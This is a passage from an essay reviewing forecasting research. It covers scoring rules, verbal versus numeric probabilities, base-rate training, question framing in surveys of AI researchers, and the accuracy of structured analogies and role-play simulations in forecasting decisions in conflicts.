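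A second limitation is that the researchers scored only the option with the highest frequency. Suppose a student first thinks a strike is 90% likely, then lowers this to 60% after thinking about similar disputes. If strikes follow in about 60% of such disputes, the student is now much better calibrated but still forecasts a strike, so the hit rate is unchanged. This matters because much of the psychological research was about overconfidence and excessive optimism, and correcting those errors often changes how likely the favourite seems without changing which option is the favourite.

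The participants also had little distributional information. The curriculum specialist in Kahneman's story could remember real teams and what had happened to them. Probably few of the students had followed many hostile takeovers or disputes over rivers, and imagining 100 of them doesn't show how real ones ended. A student could decide that an outcome was 40% likely and write down 40, which looks like a frequency but comes from the same reasoning as in the single-answer format.

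The frequency format might help experts more than novices, because experts can recall more cases. Everyone in this experiment was a novice, so the result doesn't show whether the format would have helped the specialists in the main study.

Even a forecaster who knows many past cases has to decide which of them are similar. Cosmides and Tooby illustrate the problem with an imaginary Mrs X, who is 49 and whose mother had breast cancer. In their made-up figures, 4% of women aged 35 to 50 develop the disease in a year, 11% of women aged 45 to 90, and 22% of women in the older group whose mothers had it. Mrs X belongs to all three groups, so no single frequency gives her risk. Narrowing the group to women who resemble her more closely does not solve the problem, because the number of cases shrinks until only Mrs X is left.

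CenturyTel likewise belongs among the targets of hostile bids, among telephone companies that received offers, and among companies whose managers and employees hold a large block of votes. Outcomes may differ considerably between these groups. The students had to choose a group themselves, and their answers don't show which one they chose. Two students with the same knowledge could have given different frequencies because they were imagining different sets of takeovers.

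Kahneman and Tversky had proposed a procedure that demands much more than a change of wording. The expert first chooses a reference class whose outcomes are known or can be estimated, and works out how those outcomes are distributed. The expert then makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand and judges how predictable such cases are. Finally, the expert moves the estimate towards the average for the class, and moves it further the less predictable the cases are. The frequency format did not guide the students through these steps, and they may not have taken them, so its failure to help is weak evidence against the full procedure.

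The frequency format may also have made no difference because people see each conflict as unique and so do not find it natural to imagine 100 similar ones. Kahneman and Lovallo had described a tendency among decision makers in general to see cases as unique. Kahneman and Tversky had warned that knowing a case in detail can keep people from seeing that other cases are relevant, and the students read the question along with a description of the personalities and grievances in a single dispute.

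The explanation is plausible, but the hit rates can't confirm it, because they would be much the same if the students had tried hard to think of similar conflicts and knew of none. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by asking for the frequencies before showing students the details of the case, or by asking students to name the conflicts they were thinking of, which is close to what Green and Armstrong did with experts in their work on structured analogies.

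### Scoring the probabilities

A hit rate leaves out most of what a student writes in the frequency format. To use more of it, Green (2008), in *Assessing probabilistic forecasts about particular situations*, converted the percentages and frequencies from his research on conflicts into probabilities. He compared these with unequivocal forecasts, in which one decision is certain and the others have zero probability. The probabilistic forecasts were no more skilful than the unequivocal ones.

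He had few probabilities to work with because most participants in that research had chosen a single decision. To get more, he used a rule to derive probabilities from the analogies that experts had listed. He also pooled the single answers of people who had used the same method on the same conflict, so an option chosen by three out of 12 people would get a probability of 25%. Both steps are reasonable ways to produce probabilities, but neither tests whether an individual forecasts better when asked for frequencies.

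The choice of score is a bigger problem. Green considered two skill scores, one based on the Brier score, which squares the errors, and one based on absolute errors. He used the absolute-error score for the comparison because he found that it matched the interests of decision makers more closely.

Absolute error has some advantages. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that a mean absolute error of 0.29 means that forecasts were 0.29 from the truth on average, whereas the square root of a Brier score can't be read that way. Absolute error may also suit some decisions. If a company sets aside money in proportion to the probability of a strike, an error of 20 percentage points misplaces twice as much money as an error of 10.

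Forecasters can improve their absolute-error score by overstating their confidence. If a forecaster gives a probability of f to the option that occurs, the absolute errors over all the options add up to 2 × (1 − f). The forecaster therefore does best on average by giving 100% to the favourite, however weak a favourite it is. For example, if the cautious takeover forecast of 40%, 35% and 25% is exactly right, an honest forecaster who reports those probabilities will have a larger average error than one who claims to be certain of the first option.

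| Forecast | Average absolute error | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (40/35/25) | 1.31 | 0.655 |
| Overstated (100/0/0) | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Lower is better on both scores. The overstated forecast has a lower absolute error than the honest one, although it is wrong 60% of the time, but its Brier score is almost twice as high. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters get their best expected result by stating what they really believe. The Brier score is proper, but Broecker (2004), in slides on evaluating weather forecasts, pointed out that a score based simply on the probability given to the actual outcome is not. Absolute error, added up over the options, depends only on that probability.

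An unequivocal forecast is in effect a claim of certainty, and absolute error favours such claims even when, as with Green's participants, forecasters are not trying to exploit the score. A forecaster who always named the most likely decision would tend to have a lower absolute error than one who gave perfectly calibrated probabilities.

The effect is easy to see at the students' level of accuracy. On questions with three options, a forecaster who names one decision with certainty and is right a third of the time has an average absolute error of 1.33. So does a forecaster who admits to having no idea and gives each option a probability of one third. On the Brier score, the first gets 1.33 and the second 0.667. The second is clearly better for a government deciding how heavily to rely on a forecast, because the first would have it prepare for the wrong decision two times out of three with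 no warning that the forecast might be mistaken.

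## Other tests of how the question is asked

The form of a question can change the answers people give, and it can make those answers more accurate. Researchers can show a change by putting the same question in two forms to similar groups and comparing the replies, but to show a gain in accuracy they also have to wait for the outcome and score both groups. Green and Armstrong scored their students' answers and found no gain in accuracy from asking for frequencies. Many other studies of question format only compare answers, often because the events in question are decades away.

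### Numbers and verbal categories

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Castro. Their written report to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success", and Kennedy thought this meant the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses this story to introduce a test of how much accuracy forecasts lose when they use such phrases.

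The researchers used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. There were 888,328 forecasts, all given as percentages, by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics and economics. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into ranges that matched the vocabulary of intelligence reports, and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range. They used two ranges for verbs such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not, three for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven for the official list of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". For example, a forecast of 90% becomes 83.3% with three ranges and 75% with two.

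The table gives the median rise in the Brier score per question after this rounding. Superforecasters are the 2% of volunteers with the best scores in a year.

| Forecasters | Seven official phrases | Three confidence levels | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
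| All forecasters | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

Rounding made every group less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most. Their percentage losses are large partly because their scores were already low. On the 0-to-1 scale used here, where lower is better, someone who says 98% and is right scores 0.0004. Rounding 98% to 75% raises the score to 0.0625, 156 times as high.

Friedman and colleagues conclude that analysts should add numbers to their verbal judgments. The case for doing so is strong where analysts write "high confidence" or "we judge", but much weaker where they use the seven official phrases, which worsen most forecasters' scores by less than 1%. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 categories, so seven phrases are too few only for unusually good forecasters.

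Rounding to a midpoint also makes bold forecasts more cautious, which alone might explain the losses. The researchers checked this by rounding to the average of the forecasts in each range instead, and the findings held. Superforecasters lost accuracy in every part of the scale. Across all forecasters, though, rounding the most extreme forecasts into seven equal ranges slightly improved the median score, which suggests that some people were overconfident near 0 and 100%.

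None of the volunteers answered in words. The study shows that converting their numbers into verbal categories would have lost information, but people who have to choose between "likely" and "very likely" may think about the question differently from the start. The researchers point out that a randomised comparison would be difficult, because nobody can score "high confidence" without deciding what probability it stands for.

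Readers can also misunderstand probabilities expressed in words, as Kennedy did. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that people interpret phrases such as "very likely" in different ways. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021) found in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* that readers' interpretations were closer to the official meanings when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. Giving a number can therefore help readers even when it doesn't improve the forecaster's accuracy.

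### Training in base rates

The Good Judgment Project also tested a training module that was much closer to Kahneman and Tversky's full procedure than a change of wording is. The project randomly assigned volunteers either to the module, which took less than an hour, or to no training (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Developing expert political judgment*). The module taught them to look for a comparison class, or reference class, and to start from its base rate. It also covered averaging independent estimates, updating on new evidence and common biases. Both groups then forecast real events for most of a year.

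Training in probability improved forecasts in all four years of the tournament, lowering Brier scores by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Kokotajlo (2019) illustrates the size of these gains in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Someone who is 80% sure of every forecast, and right 80% of the time, has a Brier score of 0.32 on the 0-to-2 scale. To lower that score by 10%, they would need to be about 83% sure and right 83% of the time. The gain is modest, but the training took only an hour of reading. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that it improved both calibration and discrimination.

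It is less clear that base rates were responsible. In the first year, the project gave another group a module on scenarios instead, which taught them to question their assumptions, identify the main causes at work and consider the best and worst cases. This group's scores improved by 11%, about as much as those of the group trained in probability. So the benefit might have come from any sensible instruction, or from taking the task more seriously. In some years the trained volunteers also updated their forecasts more often, which accounted for part of their advantage.

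The evidence for base rates in particular comes from the fourth year, when trained volunteers could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Using comparison classes was the only principle with a statistically significant link to better scores. The researchers had adjusted the scores for the difficulty of each question, so easy questions alone don't explain the link. But the volunteers chose when to use comparison classes, and those who used them may have been better forecasters anyway. A proper test would train one group in comparison classes and nothing else.

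The researchers analysed only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year. If the training made less committed volunteers more likely to give up, those who remained would look better than the untrained group even if they had learned nothing. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the groups were of similar size and the gain appeared four times.

The volunteers' gain from training is consistent with the students' failure to benefit from frequencies. Unlike the students, the volunteers had learned how to choose a comparison class and could look up what had happened in real cases.

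### Intervals and quantiles

Some forecasts give a range for a quantity or a date. Forecasters are usually asked for a best guess and for lower and upper limits that they are, say, 80% sure contain the true value. People tend to make such ranges too narrow. Speirs‐Bridge and colleagues tried a four-step version, in which experts give realistic lower and upper limits and a best guess, with no required level of confidence, and then rate their confidence in the range.

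In two small studies, epidemiologists and public health experts forecast rates of infectious disease, and in a third, ecologists and biologists estimated populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so than in earlier research. In the two studies that compared the methods, with 58 experts in total, the four-step method reduced overconfidence by about 0.61 standard deviations relative to the three-step one. The 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or close to nothing.

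Because the researchers knew the true values, this is evidence about accuracy, but only about one aspect of it, calibration. An expert can become better calibrated by widening every range, without making a more accurate best guess.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of asking for a whole probability distribution. It recruited 1,147 people online to forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble on a given day. In the probability format, participants divided 100% among five ranges of values. In the quantile format, participants were given the percentages and filled in the values. For 5%, for example, they had to name an exchange rate so low that they saw only a 5% chance of the actual rate being at or below it.

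Quantiles made it easier to tell good forecasters from bad ones. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 with quantiles and 0.26 with probabilities. Simulations suggested that this was because a poor forecaster who put nearly all their probability on an unlikely range could get a perfect score by luck when the value fell there. People who pick one decision from a short list can also be right by luck. Green and Armstrong's experts forecast only a few conflicts each, so it would have been hard to tell from their hit rates whether some were much better than the rest.

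Zhu and colleagues scored the two formats with different rules, so the experiment doesn't show that quantile forecasts are closer to the truth. Some participants also misunderstood the quantile questions and gave lower values for higher percentages.

The scale on which people draw a forecast can change it. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) reports that distributions forecasters drew on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the value, had long upper tails once the researchers converted them back to ordinary numbers. The tails were longer for more distant dates. Distributions drawn on an ordinary scale had little skew. The forecasters probably did not intend the long tails, since their curves would have looked reasonable on the logarithmic scale.

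### Percentages and odds

According to Kokotajlo, the organisers of the Good Judgment tournament chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. Outside that range, the form of the question can matter a great deal. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance of disasters such as human extinction. For the same project, the researchers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

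In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate for extinction was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than the earlier estimate of 5% (1 in 20). The median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million.

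The follow-up changed both the unit and the examples, so the result can't show which mattered more. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, so 2% may feel like a way of saying "very unlikely". But both new medians were a little beyond the odds for the newborn, as if people had judged extinction against the examples and placed it just past the end of their range. Giving another group the same ten examples as percentages would separate the two effects.

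Nobody can say which set of answers is more accurate, since the outcome won't be known until 2100. But the two sets can't both be right, and a gap this wide suggests that most respondents had no definite probability in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, explained in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but exaggerate it once they are asked to think about it. Karger said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. Specialists who have thought about these risks for years may be less easily swayed than the public, but the follow-up did not test them.

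### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest experiments on framing in AI forecasting come from a series of surveys of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 when AI would reach various milestones. A random half received fixed-year questions, which ask how likely the milestone is within, for example, 10, 20 or 40 years. The other half received fixed-probability questions, which ask in how many years the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

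One milestone was unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fixed-year group's answers implied a 50% chance of this within 34 years, and the fixed-probability group's implied the same chance within 17. The researchers had found a gap in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the gap also appears in the raw answers. The median answer to the fixed-year question was a 30% chance within 20 years, while the median answer to the fixed-probability question was a 50% chance within 20 years.

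Part of the gap may come from people who doubt that the milestone will ever arrive. They can answer a fixed-year question with a low probability for every date, but on a fixed-probability question they have to name a year by which the chance will be 90%, which nudges them to accept that such a year exists. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote that they did not know which framing was more accurate, and gave the two equal weight in their headline figures.

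Researchers can score both formats as milestones are reached or missed, but the result will be hard to interpret. If AI progresses faster than most people expected, the format that produces earlier dates will score better on nearly every milestone, even if it doesn't improve anyone's reasoning. A convincing test would need several periods, some with faster progress than expected and some with slower.

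The gap was even wider between two questions about what looks like almost the same event. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047, but did not reach 50% for all occupations until 2116. The wording may not explain the whole gap. The occupations question came after several others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Adamczewski found that the earlier date had received far more publicity. He recommends combining the two, which gives 2073 by his method.

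The share of researchers in the survey who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction also varied with the wording of the question, from 38% to 51%.

A later survey also compared fixed years with fixed probabilities. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive or feel things from its own point of view. They fitted a curve to each person's answers, and the medians of the curves did not differ significantly between the two formats (p = 0.88).

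The raw answers suggest that the format may still matter, despite what looks like a failure to replicate. AI researchers asked for the probability by 2100 gave a median of 70%, while those asked for the year when the probability would reach 90% gave a median of 2100. For the public, the median was 60% by 2100 in the first format and 90% by 2075 in the second. Dreksler and colleagues note that people could not answer "never" in the fixed-probability format, which may have made those forecasts too early. In a separate question, the public's median probability for "never" was 25%. Someone who gives "never" a 25% chance should not expect the probability to reach 90% in any year. The difference between the formats may therefore be mostly at high probabilities, where a comparison of medians would miss it.

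Rewording a question when reporting the results can also change what the answers seem to mean. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of results from its panel of AI experts, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress was the closest description of events. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, should also have answered 23%. A critic pointed this out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), and the institute reworded its report.

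### Which results concern strategic decisions

Of all these studies, only the two that use the Good Judgment Project's data include many decisions by strategic actors. For example, the volunteers forecast whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date and whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile. They also forecast China's growth rate, which is not itself a decision. Neither study gives separate results for decisions. However, Friedman and colleagues sorted the questions into 15 topics and found that the topic hardly affected how much precision helped, which is some reason to expect the finding to hold for decisions too.

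The volunteers' task was still very different from Green and Armstrong's. The volunteers knew which governments they were forecasting, could follow the news and revise their answers, and on average made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. Most of the questions about decisions also asked whether somebody would act before a deadline. Forecasters can get some guidance on such questions by counting how often a government has done such a thing in a typical three months. It is harder to find a base rate for each of four possible outcomes of a hostile takeover bid.

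The evidence on intervals and quantiles comes from questions about diseases, marine animals and quantities such as exchange rates. Quantiles can't be used to forecast a choice between unordered options, such as whether a board will sell the whole company or one division, but they could be used to forecast the price or date of the sale. Asking for odds instead of percentages matters for decisions that are very unlikely in any given year, such as a nuclear attack, but probably not for an ordinary strike or merger.

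The surveys of AI researchers leave decisions out. Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, and told respondents to ignore whether the laboratory would choose to. The gap between answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions was therefore measured in forecasts of capability. A similar gap could easily appear in forecasts of decisions, since a question about when a company will release a model can take either form, and the company may never release it. Until somebody tests this, it would be sensible to ask such questions both ways and treat a wide gap between the answers as a sign that the forecasters have no settled view.

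## Experiments with analogies and role-play

Rewording the question did not help Green and Armstrong's students, but two other methods produced more accurate forecasts. On the same eight conflicts, experts who first listed and rated similar past cases were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts using unaided judgment. Groups of students who acted out the conflicts were right 62% of the time.

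### Structured analogies

With structured analogies, people name real situations similar to the one they are forecasting, rather than imagining 100 of them as in the frequency format. People often use analogies anyway, but Green and Armstrong suspected that they stop looking once they find one that supports the forecast they already favour. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, after comparing it only with Milford Haven, a British oil port. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

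The method has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the conflict, with a list of possible decisions.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how close they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy from 0 to 10 for similarity, and notes which of the listed decisions is closest to the way it ended.
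5. The administrator applies a fixed rule. In this study, the outcome of the highest-rated analogy became the expert's forecast.

Green and Armstrong reproduce a completed questionnaire about the CenturyTel takeover. The expert, who had more than 20 years' experience in conflict management, listed three analogies and rated their similarity to the case: a bank takeover (8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of facilities (3). The bank takeover implied a sale of the whole company at about $43 a share, so that became the forecast. It was wrong. The merger of facilities, rated least similar, implied the correct answer.

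The administrator derives the forecast because experts do not always follow their own analogies. When experts made their own forecasts after completing the exercise, they were right 42% of the time. In 22 cases their forecasts contradicted their analogies, and only 25% of those forecasts were right, compared with 45% when the administrator applied the rule to the same analogies. Forecasts from four other rules, which used all 210 analogies, were right 39% or 40% of the time. The researchers chose their rule before testing it, so they did not select it for its results, but another reasonable choice would have roughly halved the lead over unaided judgment.

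Structured analogies did better than unaided judgment on all but one of the eight conflicts, the nurses' dispute. Most of the gain came from two conflicts. Experts' hit rate rose from 50% to 92% on the Euphrates dispute and from 18% to 57% on the football dispute, while the average gain on the other six was less than five percentage points. Treating the eight conflicts as the sample gives an overall gain of 14 points, with a margin of error of about 16. Hindsight may also have helped, because experts who considered the 1982 football dispute two decades later could use strikes that happened after it as analogies.

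Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and they counted experts who could not think of any analogies as unaided. A stricter comparison would keep those experts in the analogies group. On the six conflicts where this is possible, the published figures imply a hit rate of about 43% for everyone asked for analogies and 32% for experts simply asked what would happen, so the advantage of analogies remains but is a little smaller.

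### Experts with the best analogies

Armstrong wrote in Wharton Magazine that experts using structured analogies were right 60% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided experts. The 60% comes from only 23 forecasts, by experts who could think of at least two analogies and had experience of the most similar one, either their own or through someone close to them. The other 72 forecasts in that comparison were right 39% of the time.

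The 60% therefore describes a selected group, while the 32% describes unaided experts in general. People who have lived through several similar disputes might forecast well without any method. Testing this would require unaided forecasts from equally well-informed people. Green and Armstrong also looked at several characteristics of the experts, and the 60% combines the two most closely linked to accuracy. Some of the difference could be luck, since the margin of error on 23 forecasts is about 20 percentage points either way.

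Some evidence suggests that the analogies themselves helped. Experts with more years in conflict management, and those who rated their experience of similar conflicts highly, were slightly less accurate than the others, so the 23 successful forecasts probably did not come just from the most senior people. Selecting experts by their analogies is also a fair way to use the method, because an administrator can do it before anyone knows the outcome. However, the 23 forecasts were only 16% of the 141 from people asked for analogies, so this approach requires many experts.

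### Analogies in other hands

In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) tested a simpler version, in which experts list and rate analogies but then make their own forecasts. They asked 55 experts about two government schemes in an EU country. One gave students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other trained parents in internet safety. The five questions were mainly about take-up, such as what percentage of eligible students would buy a laptop.

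The 20 experts who used analogies had an average error of 87%, which was 8.4% lower than the 95% average for 20 unaided experts. That gain depends entirely on one question, about how many weeks it would take for half the eligible students to join the laptop scheme. The answer was 3.5 weeks, and the unaided experts were wrong by an average of 7.5 weeks. Without this question, the average error is 72% for the experts who used analogies and 65% for the unaided experts. The experiment was also a weak test of the method, because the experts recalled only about one analogy each.

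Group methods did better. Delphi, an anonymous survey in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, reduced the error by 27%. A group of five experts who met over dinner and pooled their analogies reduced it by 54%, but this was only one group, and all its members were highly experienced.

Nikolopoulos was also among the researchers in the second test. Litsiou, Polychronakis, Karami and colleagues (2019), in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, gave MBA students a disguised description of a space mission and asked them to choose, from five ranges, the share of its scientific objectives it would achieve. They chose correctly 22.6% of the time unaided, 27.3% with analogies and 57.1% in discussion groups.

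The apparent gain from analogies probably arose because some students dropped out. The percentages imply 12 correct answers from 53 students the first time and 12 from 44 the second. The groups came last, a week after the students had first seen the question, and they had internet access.

These studies give structured analogies little independent support. Neither concerned a conflict, since take-up of a subsidy depends on thousands of households making separate choices and the success of a space mission depends largely on engineering. *Long-Term Economic Forecasting with Structured Analogies and Interaction Groups* (Alghassab, Nikolopoulos and colleagues, 2019), a later paper from the same circle of researchers, was not designed to measure accuracy.

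### Role thinking

Role thinking follows the common advice to imagine yourself in the other person's position. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War, later suggested that doing so was important for predicting an opponent's decisions. Armstrong reports that some people in US intelligence and in business said they already did this.

Role thinking did not help the naval postgraduates and students described earlier, whose hit rates over nine conflicts were 31% and 33%, about the same as for unaided judgment. Green and Armstrong (2009) found in *Role thinking* that groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

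An earlier experiment, described in *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001), suggested that knowing the roles is not enough to improve forecasts. Forty-eight pairs of people received the role descriptions for the Philco plan and the Dutch artists' protest. Each pair discussed the case from the decision makers' point of view and then made a forecast. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of pairs who had not seen the descriptions.

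### Simulated interaction

In simulated interaction, nobody is asked to predict what the real parties will do. Participants play the parties, and their group's decision becomes the forecast. Green ran his sessions as follows:

1. Each participant received a description of one role and adopted it for the whole session.
2. Only then did participants read about the conflict.
3. They formed groups with one person in each role, put on name badges and introduced themselves in character.
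4. They negotiated, in formal meetings or private conversations, and could improvise as long as they stayed in character.
5. When they reached a decision or ran out of time, each participant recorded the outcome by choosing from a list. If there had been no decision, they chose the one they thought the group would have reached.

For the nurses' dispute, each group had two managers, two union representatives and a mediator. If the two sides had not agreed within 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. The British Steel simulation had ten roles, including the chairman and the finance director. The role-players were mostly students. Green (2003) reports in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* that 492 people produced 105 forecasts, nearly five people per forecast.

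The order in which players read their roles and the facts can affect the outcome. Armstrong cited an experiment on a legal dispute in which 47 pairs read their roles first and 47 pairs read the facts first, and the two groups' negotiations ended differently. He recommended about ten sessions for each conflict, five with one description and five with another, because the wording can also influence the result. He did not know whether players should act as they would themselves or as they think the real person would, and suggested trying both.

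The table gives the hit rates, with the number of forecasts in brackets. The last column shows how much simulated interaction reduced error compared with game theorists' forecasts.

| Conflict | Structured analogies | Game theorists | Simulated interaction | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest | 27% (11) | 6% (17) | 29% (14) | 24% |
| CenturyTel takeover | 8% (12) | 0% (7) | 40% (10) | 40% |
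| British Steel investment | 38% (8) | 22% (18) | 59% (17) | 47% |
| American football pay | 57% (14) | 29% (17) | 60% (10) | 44% |
| Students' association grievance | 36% (14) | 43% (7) | 60% (10) | 30% |
| Philco's supermarket plan | 50% (12) | 23% (13) | 75% (12) | 68% |
| Nurses' pay | 57% (14) | 50% (14) | 82% (22) | 64% |
| Euphrates dispute | 92% (12) | 75% (8) | 90% (10) | 60% |
| Average over conflicts | 46% (97) | 31% (101) | 62% (105) | 47% |

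Simulated interaction was more accurate than the game theorists on all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance only once in 256 times. It was also more accurate than structured analogies on seven conflicts. The most informative comparison is with students who used unaided judgment, because the role-players knew no more about takeovers or rivers than they did. Those students were right 31% of the time, and the role-players were right twice as often.

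### Averaging the error reduction

For the nurses' dispute, game theorists were wrong 50% of the time and role-players 18%, an error reduction of (50 − 18) ÷ 50 = 64%. The eight reductions average 47%, the figure Green reports, which is slightly more than the 45% calculated from the overall rates.

The two results differ because the 47% weights all eight conflicts equally, while the 45% weights each conflict in proportion to the game theorists' errors on it. They were wrong only 25% of the time on the Euphrates dispute, so its reduction of 60% has a weight of less than 5%. They were always wrong on the CenturyTel takeover, so its reduction of 40% has a weight of 18%. The average by conflict is higher because the conflicts that the game theorists found easiest had fairly large reductions. Both methods are valid. The 45% is the share of errors a forecaster would avoid over the whole set, and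 the 47% is the average reduction per conflict.

### Combining the sessions

Someone preparing for a strike would run several role-play sessions and look at all the results. The role-players' most common decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Taking the most common forecast works when the correct answer gets more forecasts than any other, even without a majority. In the CenturyTel simulations, only four of the ten groups ended with the sale of the mobile business alone, but that was still the most common outcome.

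The exception was the artists' protest, where the most common result was a compromise close to what happened. According to Green, 13 of the 14 groups chose either the government's actual decision or a similar one.

Seven out of eight is a strong record, but with so few conflicts the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. Some of the seven were also close, and a result of four groups out of ten could easily change with another ten groups.

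Role-play sessions can also provide a probability. If four out of five end in a strike, Armstrong would forecast an 80% chance of one. That is a sensible starting point, but nobody has shown that such probabilities are well calibrated, and doing so would take far more than eight conflicts.

Role-play costs slightly more than unaided forecasting. Green estimated in 2002 that ten role-play forecasts cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, compared with 42 hours for ten unaided forecasts by students. Both totals include 40 hours for writing the description of the situation, which every method needs.

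### What acting adds

Role-players only have to decide what to do next, because they have just seen the other side's move, whereas someone forecasting alone has to predict a long series of moves and replies.

Role-players also have something to win or lose, even if only in the game. Armstrong thinks experts are better at identifying what should happen than what will happen. An outside expert can see both sides' interests and a reasonable compromise between them, while a role-player may reject an insulting offer on the spot. This fits the game theorists' forecasts, which tended to be more moderate than what the parties did.

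Discussion within one side can have a similar effect. In the Panalba case, a drug company's board had to decide whether to withdraw a drug that medical scientists considered unsafe. One research team asked 44 people to imagine being a board member who had to vote without attending the meeting, and 39% voted to withdraw the drug. If boards of seven such people had voted independently, about a quarter of the boards would have withdrawn it. When participants met as boards, none withdrew it, and neither did any of the 83 boards in Armstrong's own sessions.

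The psychologist Mixon similarly found that acting out a situation gave a far better forecast than opinion did. In Milgram's experiment, an experimenter told people to give electric shocks to a "learner", and 65% obeyed to the end. Psychology students had expected 1% to do so. Of the 30 people who acted out the situation for Mixon, 80% obeyed fully. This study tested obedience rather than strategy, but it came from outside Green and Armstrong's group.

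Role-play seems to improve forecasts because participants deal with the other side, rather than because they spend more time on the case. Role-players in the British Steel simulation had between half an hour and an hour, while the students who forecast that decision alone took 15 minutes on average. But game theorists who spent longer were no more accurate, and experts who discussed their analogies with colleagues did no better than those who worked alone. The 48 pairs who talked through the roles without meeting an opponent gained no accuracy either.

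Professional experience may help role-players little, or even hinder them. Armstrong suggests that experts might be unable to put aside their own view of a conflict and adopt a character's. Green's experiments provide direct evidence only from ten experienced negotiators, managers and mediators, who acted out the nurses' dispute in two groups. Neither group reached an agreement in 90 minutes, but both correctly predicted the outcome when they said what they thought would have followed. Two groups are too few to compare with the students.

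Organisations may also find the results hard to believe. Before New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, managers at the rival company Contact Energy played the firms that would compete in the new market. They behaved so differently from how they expected the real market to behave that they ignored the results. One of them later told Green that the exercise had "foretold the future".

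### How far to trust the role-play results

Nearly all this evidence comes from Green, Armstrong and their collaborators. In 2005 Green found nobody else who had compared the accuracy of reasonable alternative methods for such decisions. Armstrong had collected 36 of the 105 role-play forecasts before Green began, and the later studies reused the same conflicts. Even the 60% average for nine conflicts is probably not new evidence, because it is exactly the average for the original eight plus Armstrong's earlier simulation of a dispute between a journal's editors and its publisher, in which 42% of forecasts were right.

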